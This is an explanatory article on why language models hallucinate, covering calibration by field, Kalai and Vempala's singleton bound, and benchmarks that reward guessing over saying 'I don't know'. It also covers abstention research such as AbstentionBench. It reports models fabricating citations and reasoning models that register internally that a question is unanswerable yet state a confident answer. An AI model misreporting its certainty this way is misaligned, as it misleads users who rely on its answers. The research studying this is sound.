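For each group of subjects, Cacioli calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. The table gives the average over all models.

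| Subjects | How well confidence separated right from wrong |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional (such as law, medicine and accounting) | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Models had their lowest accuracy on the professional questions, 82.8%, but their confidence was most useful there. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models' confidence were least reliable in high-stakes fields. Cacioli suggests, but did not test, that professional questions often depend on a specific piece of knowledge, so a model may have a clearer sign of whether it has that knowledge, whereas in formal reasoning a series of plausible steps can end in a wrong answer.

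Unlike calibration error, the measure depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a model can be very overconfident and still do well. A model that gave 95% confidence to every correct answer and 90% to every wrong one would score a perfect 1, but a user who trusted any answer given with at least 90% confidence would accept every mistake. Multiple-choice questions also leave no room for invention, because the model has to pick one of four supplied answers.

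The ranking of fields is also rather fragile. The lead of professional subjects over factual recall was not statistically significant. Their lead over science and formal reasoning was not significant either when Cacioli compared individual subjects instead of groups. Subjects within a group were no more alike than subjects from different groups. The model made a larger difference than the field, with overall scores ranging from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

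Small data-processing errors can also distort such results. In the first version of the study, Cacioli's software filled in 980 missing confidence values for one OpenAI model with 50. The model scored 0.530, which made its confidence look almost useless for identifying its errors. Without the false values, it scored 0.800.

Calibration error is hard to compare between fields because it changes with the difficulty of the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* by keeping the subject constant. They told 11 models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities from American life tables.

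When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be up to 20 years off, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, as people tend to be.

The effect of difficulty could easily look like a difference between fields. If a researcher compared hard legal questions with easy general knowledge questions, models would seem overconfident about law even if the subject had no effect. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in the models without extended reasoning and by less than 2 points in the reasoning models. These figures come from one unusual task, but they suggest that part of any difference between fields would shrink with better models.

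A single calibration figure for a field would also hide large differences within it, such as those between Dahl and colleagues' questions about Supreme Court cases. According to *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Xiong and colleagues compared ways of getting models to state their confidence and found that every method's results varied substantially between domains. So calibration seems to depend on the subject, but there is no good evidence that it gets worse as the stakes rise.

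### Why some fields have more recorded incidents

Law seems to have an unusually serious problem partly because people have collected more than 2,000 court decisions that mention it. But an incident enters such a collection only after several things have happened:

recorded incidents = uses × chance of fabrication × chance that the user misses it × chance that someone else finds and publishes it

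Each chance applies only to the cases left after the previous step. The following numbers are invented to show how two fields with the same rate of fabrication can have very different records.

| | Court filings | Internal engineering notes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of a model | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of fabrication | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the user misses it | 40% | 40% |
| Fabrications that users miss | 2,000 | 2,000 |
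| Chance that someone else finds and publishes it | 25% | 0.1% |
| Recorded incidents | 500 | 2 |

Court filings have 250 times as many recorded incidents as engineering notes, although users missed the same number of fabrications in both. The engineering notes have more that nobody ever found, 1,998 compared with 1,500. Now suppose that engineers use models ten times as often and that the models fabricate twice as often for them. Users would miss 40,000 fabrications, 20 times as many as in court filings, but only 40 would be recorded, compared with 500 for court filings, so ranking the two fields by recorded incidents would put them in the wrong order.

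The last factor is probably high in law for reasons that have little to do with how models work. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check citations, and the judge may describe an invented one in a public decision. An engineer who finds an invented voltage rating in a colleague's notes will probably just correct it. Published papers fall in between, since anyone can look up their references but few reviewers do.

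When a model invents a software package, the user usually finds out at once because the installation fails. The error may then never be recorded as an incident, so models can invent packages often while producing few known incidents.

High stakes can raise the number of recorded incidents by giving opponents, regulators and journalists more reason to look for mistakes, or lower it by giving users more reason to check their work. The number of incidents alone therefore can't establish the rate of fabrication. To estimate that rate from the record, a researcher would also need to know the other three factors. If the estimated chance of discovery were ten times too low, for example, the estimated rate of fabrication would be ten times too high.

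The same problem affects trends over time. The fall in court cases during 2026 could reflect better models, delays in finding cases, lawyers checking more citations, or judges no longer writing about a familiar problem.

### Why readers miss invented details

The chance that a user misses a fabrication depends first on how long checking takes. The two students who checked *HALLUHARD*'s research claims needed around ten hours for ten answers, or roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers before judging what the papers supported. Even then, they disagreed on 7.5% of the content decisions. A lawyer or doctor who asks a model ten questions a day can't spend ten hours checking the answers, so most people have to decide which claims to trust from the answer itself.

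How certain a model sounds is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often models were wrong when they used strong expressions of certainty. Across all the languages tested, 15.2% of such answers from GPT-4o were incorrect, though it was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it hedged. Meta's Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate either way, so a reader who checked only their hedged answers would have found about the same share of errors as one who checked answers at random.

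The risk also depends on the reader's language. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 18% in Mandarin, the highest rate of any language in the study. A Mandarin reader who trusts confident wording as much as an English reader does can therefore accept more errors from the same model.

Readers may also be misled by a long answer with many citations, because in *HALLUHARD*'s legal results, citing more sources did not reliably come with fewer hallucinations. Fan and colleagues ran two models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Both models cited more sources at the higher levels. For GPT-5.2, the sampled claims cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at the highest level, and the hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the number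 of sources rose from 734 at the lowest level to 1,073 at the highest, but the hallucination rate fell only from 46.2% to 44.8%. Someone who trusted Opus more for its extra sources would have gained almost no accuracy and had many more citations to check.

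## Why are exact, rarely repeated details the ones that models get wrong?

Models made more mistakes on district court cases than on Supreme Court cases, on rarely used functions than on common ones, and on papers about less-studied disorders than on papers about depression. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) offers a statistical explanation for such errors. It proves that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, must invent some kinds of fact at a rate tied to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data.

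### Facts that appear only once

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, a person named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from general knowledge. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because it follows from how numbers work.

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a method that estimates how many such facts a model has missed. If a statement picked at random from the training data appears nowhere else in it, that statement would have been new to someone who had read only the rest. The share of training statements that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new.

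Suppose a training set consists of 10,000 statements about people's lunches, and 3,000 of them appear only once. The singleton rate is 30%, so about 30% of further true statements from the same source would be new to the model. The rate is a share of all statements, including repeats. If the other 7,000 statements are 700 facts stated ten times each, 81% of the distinct facts are singletons, but the rate used in the proof is still 30%.

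A model that matches its source well has to assign about 30% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, because there are many possible lunches for each one that Wilkins actually ate. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala turn this argument into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability, where n is the number of training statements:

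hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Miscalibration here means the difference between how often the model produces statements and how often they occur in real text, measured over groups of statements to which the model gives similar probability. This differs from calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy.

In the lunch example, the last term is 7 percentage points. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the term before it is only 0.03 points. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 23% of its statements. With a million training statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum would be just over 29%.

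The proof assumes that the training statements are all true and come independently from a world that does not change. It also assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala chose these ideal conditions to show that hallucination doesn't depend on bad data or misleading questions. They concede that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

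The bound also depends on all unseen statements being about equally likely to be true, so it weakens as facts become more predictable. If Wilkins eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model can learn her habit and make fewer errors.

The bound can't be made much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorises every training statement and produces random unseen ones at the singleton rate. The program is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than that rate. A real model that invents facts much more often than its singleton rate must have some other problem.

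### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues later derived the same kind of bound from a more general result, which also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. They start from the premise that a model that writes only valid statements must, in effect, be able to tell valid statements from false ones.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training source and the other half are false statements picked at random. The researchers use the model as a judge by looking at the probability it assigns to each item. If there are 1,000 possible false statements, the cut-off is one in 1,000, and the judge calls an item valid when its probability is above that. The two error rates are then related as follows:

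error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of real text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it. It measures calibration in the looser sense, which requires the two shares to match only at that cut-off.

To see why the formula holds, suppose there are 10 valid statements and 1,000 false ones, so the cut-off is 0.1%. One mistake the judge can make is to call a false statement valid because the model writes it more than 0.1% of the time. Each false statement makes up only 0.05% of the test, because the 1,000 false statements share half of it. Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error.

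The judge can also misclassify a valid statement as false. Suppose the valid statements below the cut-off make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output is also below the cut-off. At most ten valid statements are below it, each with a probability of at most 0.1%, so they account for at most 1% of the output. At least 29% of the output must therefore be false. The formula gives the same figure, since twice 15% minus 1% is 29%.

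For an arbitrary fact that was not in the training data, the judge can do no better than chance. To show this, the proof supposes that the right answers to all the unseen questions are chosen after training has finished, which changes nothing about the model. Doubling the error rate of one half in judging answers gives an error rate of one in writing them. The total error rate is then close to the share of questions whose answers were not in the training data, which the singleton rate estimates.

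A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to false responses lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. The allowance for chance is larger than in the earlier version. With 10,000 training examples it is 90 points, which leaves no guarantee. But with 100 million it is about 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 30% means that a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 28% of answers wrong.

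Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining. If a model produced statements from above the cut-off too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions. Pretraining adjusts the model until simple changes like this no longer help.

The general result also covers errors unrelated to rarity. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It processes the word as a few fragments rather than as letters, so it is poorly suited to counting them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts correctly. Errors can also come from falsehoods in the training data and from prompts unlike anything in that data.

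### Regular form and arbitrary content

Models seldom misspell words but often get birthdays wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, this is because spelling follows patterns that appear constantly in a model's training data, whereas nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. A sentence giving a birthday, like a legal citation, can therefore be well formed but wrong.

The same distinction applies to the exact details used in law, software and research, although Kalai and colleagues don't work through these examples.

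| Detail | What the pattern teaches | What the model has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Docket number | The format and the usual number of digits | The number the court gave this case |
| Section number | The numbering style and roughly which chapter to cite | The exact section and paragraph |
| Parameter value | The naming style and the usual kind of value | What this function or component accepts |
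| Effect size | The usual range and number of decimals | What this study found |

Some of these details are more arbitrary than others. Courts generally number cases in the order they arrive, so nothing about a dispute predicts its docket number. Statutes usually group sections on related subjects, so a model may cite the right part of one but the wrong paragraph. If a study reports an effect size of 0.24, an incorrect value of 0.42 looks just as plausible, and a reader who doesn't open the study has no reason to doubt it.

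The number of plausible alternatives also matters. If a component could have any of ten voltage ratings, a random guess is right one time in ten, but a random page number is almost never right. This may partly explain why GPT-4 was wrong less often about Supreme Court outcomes, where it had to choose between "affirmed" and "reversed", than about citations.

Invented package names fit the theory less well. A calibrated model that hasn't learned an arbitrary fact should spread its probability over many answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. References to nonexistent papers also tended to change from one run to the next. But when Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented package, the same name often came back every time. A model that puts most of its probability on one false name is badly calibrated about that name,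 so the singleton bound can't explain the error.

A more likely explanation is that the model has overgeneralized a pattern. For example, the invented *pandas* function *read_jsonl* follows the same naming pattern as the real *read_json* and *read_csv*. In such cases, the pattern suggests a particular answer, and the model has not learned the exception.

Neither bound depends on how much harm an error would do. If docket numbers and facts about people's lunches were repeated equally often and had equally many plausible alternatives, a calibrated model would have to invent both at the same rate. On this account, fabrication is more common in high-stakes work only to the extent that the work depends on rare, arbitrary details.

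Testing that would require counts from real training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that researchers could estimate a model's hallucination rate from simple statistics of its training data if the model is well enough calibrated. But the developers of the leading models generally keep their training data private, and neither proof includes a count of how often docket numbers or effect sizes are repeated.

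### Why models invent references that should be familiar

Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no statistical reason" for pretraining to cause hallucination on facts that tend to appear more than once, and they give references to articles and books as their example. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university websites and in several indexes. They therefore do not claim that their bound explains invented references, and the only exception they suggest is for very recent publications.

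Recency explains only some of the errors. Models did worst on the newest papers in Xu and colleagues' test, but more than a quarter of the references dated to 2000 were also invalid, even though papers from that year have had plenty of time to be repeated.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity is another cause. A model has to store references in the same parameters as everything else it learns, so it may fail to retain even a fact it has seen several times.

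The measurements fit this explanation well, because errors on cloud functions and cited papers declined gradually as the facts became more common. The singleton bound doesn't require any errors on a function that appears 50 times, so it can't account for most of this decline.

However, a fact that appears often online may appear less often in the training data, because developers usually remove duplicate documents before training. This could leave some repeated facts appearing only once, but that is unlikely for a paper cited in hundreds of different articles.

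Some parts of a reference are also repeated more often than others. A paper's title may appear in many places that omit its page numbers or DOI. This would explain why models citing real papers got titles right most often and DOIs least often.

The link between a paper and a particular claim may be rarer still. To answer a request for trials of digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, a model must connect that narrow subject with specific papers. It may have seen each paper's title many times but seldom, or never, in answer to that question. This could explain why models get references wrong even when the papers are not obscure, but the explanation is untested. Kalai and Vempala's proof doesn't cover it because the model in their proof receives no questions.

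### When a common association wins

A model can also get a fact wrong because it has learned a competing association too well. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which is separate from Kalai and colleagues' paper, gives a mathematical account of this for a choice between two candidates. The prompt favours one candidate, but the model wrongly chooses the other because it fits an association that was more common in the training data.

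*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports an experiment on how such a preference arises. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people and their associated institutions, awards and journals, so no model could already know them. They then trained existing models further on 4,000 sentences, varying how often each person appeared with certain keywords. They started each variation from the same saved model, so only the relative frequencies changed.

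In the test, the prompt gave short biographies of two people and asked a question that fitted only one of them. The biographies shared some facts but differed on the ones that decided the answer. The models' preferences shifted according to how often each person had appeared with the keyword in the training data, although the prompt contained the information needed to choose.

This mechanism could explain why models credited too many opinions to a few famous justices and attributed nonexistent papers to prominent researchers. It could also cause errors even when a search has given the model the right document. The experiment used short sentences about fictional people, added after the original pretraining, so it shows that frequency can cause such errors but not how many real fabrications are due to frequency.

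### An experiment with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton theory by controlling how often facts were repeated in the training data. They started with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 more.

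As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, so a hallucination rate of half the singleton rate can satisfy it if the models are miscalibrated enough. Miscalibration did increase with the singleton rate, but at the top of the range it would have to exceed 40 points for the bound to hold. Miao and Kearns tested whether the three quantities moved together as expected from the theory, rather than strictly checking the inequality, because the size of the effect varied with the model and the data.

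They then trained four older neural language models, two from Google's T5 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, on made-up biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The training sets had singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on more repetitive data hallucinated less and learned faster.

This supports the singleton theory, but limited capacity would also produce the same result. All the training sets had 10,000 entries, so those with more repetition contained fewer different biographies. At a singleton rate of 99.8%, almost all 10,000 were different. At 15.5%, there were at most 5,775 different biographies, because each one that wasn't a singleton took up at least two entries. The smaller number would be easier for a model with limited capacity to memorise. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have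 to keep the number of different biographies constant and change only how often each one appeared.

### What deliberate miscalibration did

According to the bound, a model can hallucinate less often than its singleton rate only if it is miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns therefore tried to miscalibrate their models by repeating a small, randomly chosen part of the training data, which made the models give the repeated statements too much probability.

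In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the statements halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. It disappeared when every statement got extra weight, because that left the relative frequencies unchanged.

Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last stage of training made the smaller T5 model hallucinate about 40% less. The singleton rate in this test was about 28%. The same change made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced the GPT-2 models' hallucinations by only 8% to 10%, and repeating them at both the start and the end had little or no effect on any of the four models. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure probably overstates how much the method would help them.

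The hallucination rate in this experiment was the share of false statements in what the models wrote without being asked a question. A model can lower this rate by keeping to the facts it has learned best. Miao and Kearns separately tested recall by asking the models for details about particular people. After the change, the T5 model's accuracy on these questions stayed roughly the same, while a normally trained model's accuracy kept improving.

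This distinction matters where fabrication does harm, as in legal research, because a lawyer usually asks about a particular point of law and can't use a true statement about another. Deliberate miscalibration made the model's free writing more accurate, but there is no sign that it helped the model answer specific questions. Miao and Kearns also warn that it could make a model mention the repeated facts too often. They suggest that repeating only singletons might work better than repeating random examples, but did not test this.

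The experiment also needs independent replication. The published version thanks Kalai and Vempala for discussions and lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match theirs. Their knowledge of the theory would make them well qualified to review it, but a test by researchers with no connection to them would be stronger evidence.

### Whether later training removes the limit

The bound applies in full only to a calibrated model, and post-training can change a model's calibration. A model that only repeats true statements from its training data never hallucinates, but if 30% of further statements from the source of that data would be new, the model is miscalibrated by at least 30 points. Subtracting those points from a singleton rate of 30% leaves a bound of zero.

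Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would imitate ordinary text poorly.

The bound allows a poorly calibrated model to have a low error rate but doesn't guarantee one. A model that loses calibration may become more cautious or more confident in false answers. When Dahl and colleagues tested GPT-4, which had been through post-training, it was overconfident and wrong on most of their questions.

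Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model in this theory has to give up innovation to avoid hallucination. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that never innovates can't hallucinate if its training data are all true, but one that does innovate will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, because it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones.

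Das and Srivastava show that more training data would not solve the problem by itself. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the training set grows, which left open the possibility that a large enough set would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava prove a bound that does not weaken as the set grows. As long as a model keeps making statements outside its training data, a larger training set can't guarantee that those statements are true.

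Their definition of hallucination is stricter than everyday use. If a model learns from a sample of Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The result also assumes that the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. That assumption fails when a model works out a sum or copies a citation from a document retrieved by a search, so the result applies best to arbitrary facts that a model states from memory.

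Post-training may also reinforce some errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tested models at successive stages of training on claims they had hallucinated along the way. Scores on these claims generally rose after a model had produced them, which suggests that it was learning from its own hallucinations. But in one Qwen3 model, scores also rose on claims it had not yet produced, so this may explain only part of the increase.

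When a model has never seen an arbitrary fact and can't look it up, it will probably be wrong unless it declines to answer. Post-training could teach models to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know".

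## Why does a model answer instead of saying that it does not know?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a docket number correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under this scoring, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right.

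Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it scores about 64 and makes about 36 errors, compared with a score of 60 and no errors if it declines to answer them. A developer who compares the two scores will prefer the version that guesses.

### How common tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In SWE-bench, a test of software repair, a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points there, while a fair reply containing invented facts may get 5 or 6.

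*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The older o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead doesn't come from greater knowledge. Subtracting just a tenth of a point for each error in the table would put GPT-5-mini first.

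They also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. Four leading models answered each question twice, and each model then checked whether its two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the system declined to answer. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard in every case.

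### A stated penalty for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the scoring rule in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t and tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies the rule to an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

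| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 paper prints the middle penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

A tester can create the same incentive by giving t points for declining to answer and none for a wrong answer. Exam boards have long used such rules. Candidates for India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT were told that they would lose points for wrong answers.

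Stating the rule matters because no single way of answering is best under every penalty. A model that is told the penalty can guess on one test and decline on another, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A model that isn't told must use the same level of caution on both. A penalty gives a model a reason to decline, but it doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about a similar rule.

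### How the threshold depends on the stakes

The same calculation works with real gains and losses. Let b be the benefit of a right answer and c the cost of a wrong one, and suppose for now that declining costs nothing. Answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

For a casual question, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good. Then c = b, and the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A false citation in a court filing can bring a fine and damage the client's case. If that harm is 19 times the benefit of a correct citation, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. The 19 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the ratio.

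A perfectly calibrated model can therefore still do too much harm, for example if it answers every question on which its confidence is above 50%, whatever the field. Suppose such a model gets 300 questions in each of two fields, 100 at each of three confidence levels. The last two columns give the net benefit, counting each right answer as 1.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Casual questions | Court filings |
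|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | +20 | −700 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | +60 | −300 |
| 98% | 98 | 2 | +96 | +60 |
| Total | 238 | 62 | +176 | −940 |

The model has the same error rate and zero calibration error in both fields. Yet it helps people with casual questions and does serious damage in court filings, where it should have answered only the 100 questions in the 98% group. A 95% threshold for all questions would fix the problem in court filings but reduce the benefit on casual questions from 176 to 96.

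Declining to answer can also do harm, and if that harm is d units, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(b + c). A lawyer who gets no citation from a chatbot can search a case database, so d is small and the threshold stays high. Someone who needs an answer at once and has nowhere else to look may be better off with a doubtful one, if the model indicates how doubtful it is.

### Whether models respond to stated stakes

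Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with four stated thresholds. All four declined more often as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, they scored between 0.14 and 0.46 points per question. With penalties of 3 and 9, they still declined far too rarely, and all of them scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

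Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models made almost no change in how often they answered when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. They told the models the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked how confident the models were in their answers. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

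Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, by comparing each stated confidence with the threshold that the penalty implied. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The researchers conclude that models' stated confidence often reflects their uncertainty, but that the models don't use it to decide whether to answer.

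The scores only weakly support the first half of that conclusion. The models' calibration errors on this exam ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. Even with the corrected decisions, every model scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Much of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions. On such hard questions, the models had poor confidence estimates as well as poor decision rules.

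A higher abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. The main test used four small open models, each saved at three stages of post-training. One version of the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and the other added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the share of questions that models declined, including some larger models that Moon tested separately.

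| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | Extra line, t = 0.5 | Extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |

The extra line greatly changed the models' behaviour, but the threshold had little effect. Without the line, the 12 versions on average declined to answer slightly less often when errors were penalised more heavily, although they should have declined more often.

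The models might have failed to follow the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, so Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model told that its answer was 70% likely to be right should give it at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored much higher, at 0.46, but the table shows that this ability barely affected its decisions when it wasn't given the probability.

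Moon's models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems, which did respond to thresholds in the *Nature* test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether confidence affects abstention by having models answer 1,000 questions, then repeating the questions with an option to decline. According to Moon, with question difficulty accounted for, confidence predicted which questions the models declined, and in one model it caused the decision. GPT-4o declined more often at higher thresholds, but still declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

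*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that confidence can guide a model's decision to answer or decline without making that decision a good one. In nearly every combination of model and question set, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would decline than of whether its answer was right. In an extreme case, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 in 98.6% of its valid responses to one set of questions, so its stated confidence barely distinguished one response from another.

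All these experiments give the stakes as points or probabilities. They don't show whether a model becomes more careful when a user mentions that the answer will go into a court filing or a building plan, which is how the stakes usually appear in practice.

### What later training does to confidence and abstention

In post-training, developers often train the model first on example answers, then on people's preferences between answers, and increasingly on problems whose answers a program can check. These stages affect abstention differently.

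Preference training tends to make models overconfident. Moon compared versions of the same models from before and after this training and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon rescaled the probabilities with a single adjustment for each version, the calibration error was about the same as before preference training. The models' confidence had become too high, but it still separated better answers from worse ones about as well as before. Calibration also worsened after reinforcement learning in the GPT-4 chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduce.

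The most extensive evidence on abstention comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that models should decline or query. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. Others contain false premises or have no known answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of training. Training on examples and preferences generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing information. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made abstention worse. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models recognised 24% fewer of the questions they should have declined. This happened even in mathematics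 and science, where reasoning training concentrates.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. Some supplied the missing information themselves. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. *AbstentionBench* used an automated judge with 88% accuracy to identify abstentions, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so the direction of the drop is more reliable than its exact size.

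Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the incentive more directly by changing the reward. In their ordinary training, a right answer to a mathematics problem earned 1 and anything else earned 0, the same scoring that rewards guessing on benchmarks. After this training, one Qwen model declined 8% of unanswerable problems, down from 30%. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones that had no answer, and rewarded the models for declining those.

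| Model | Declined unanswerable problems: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Right on school mathematics: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

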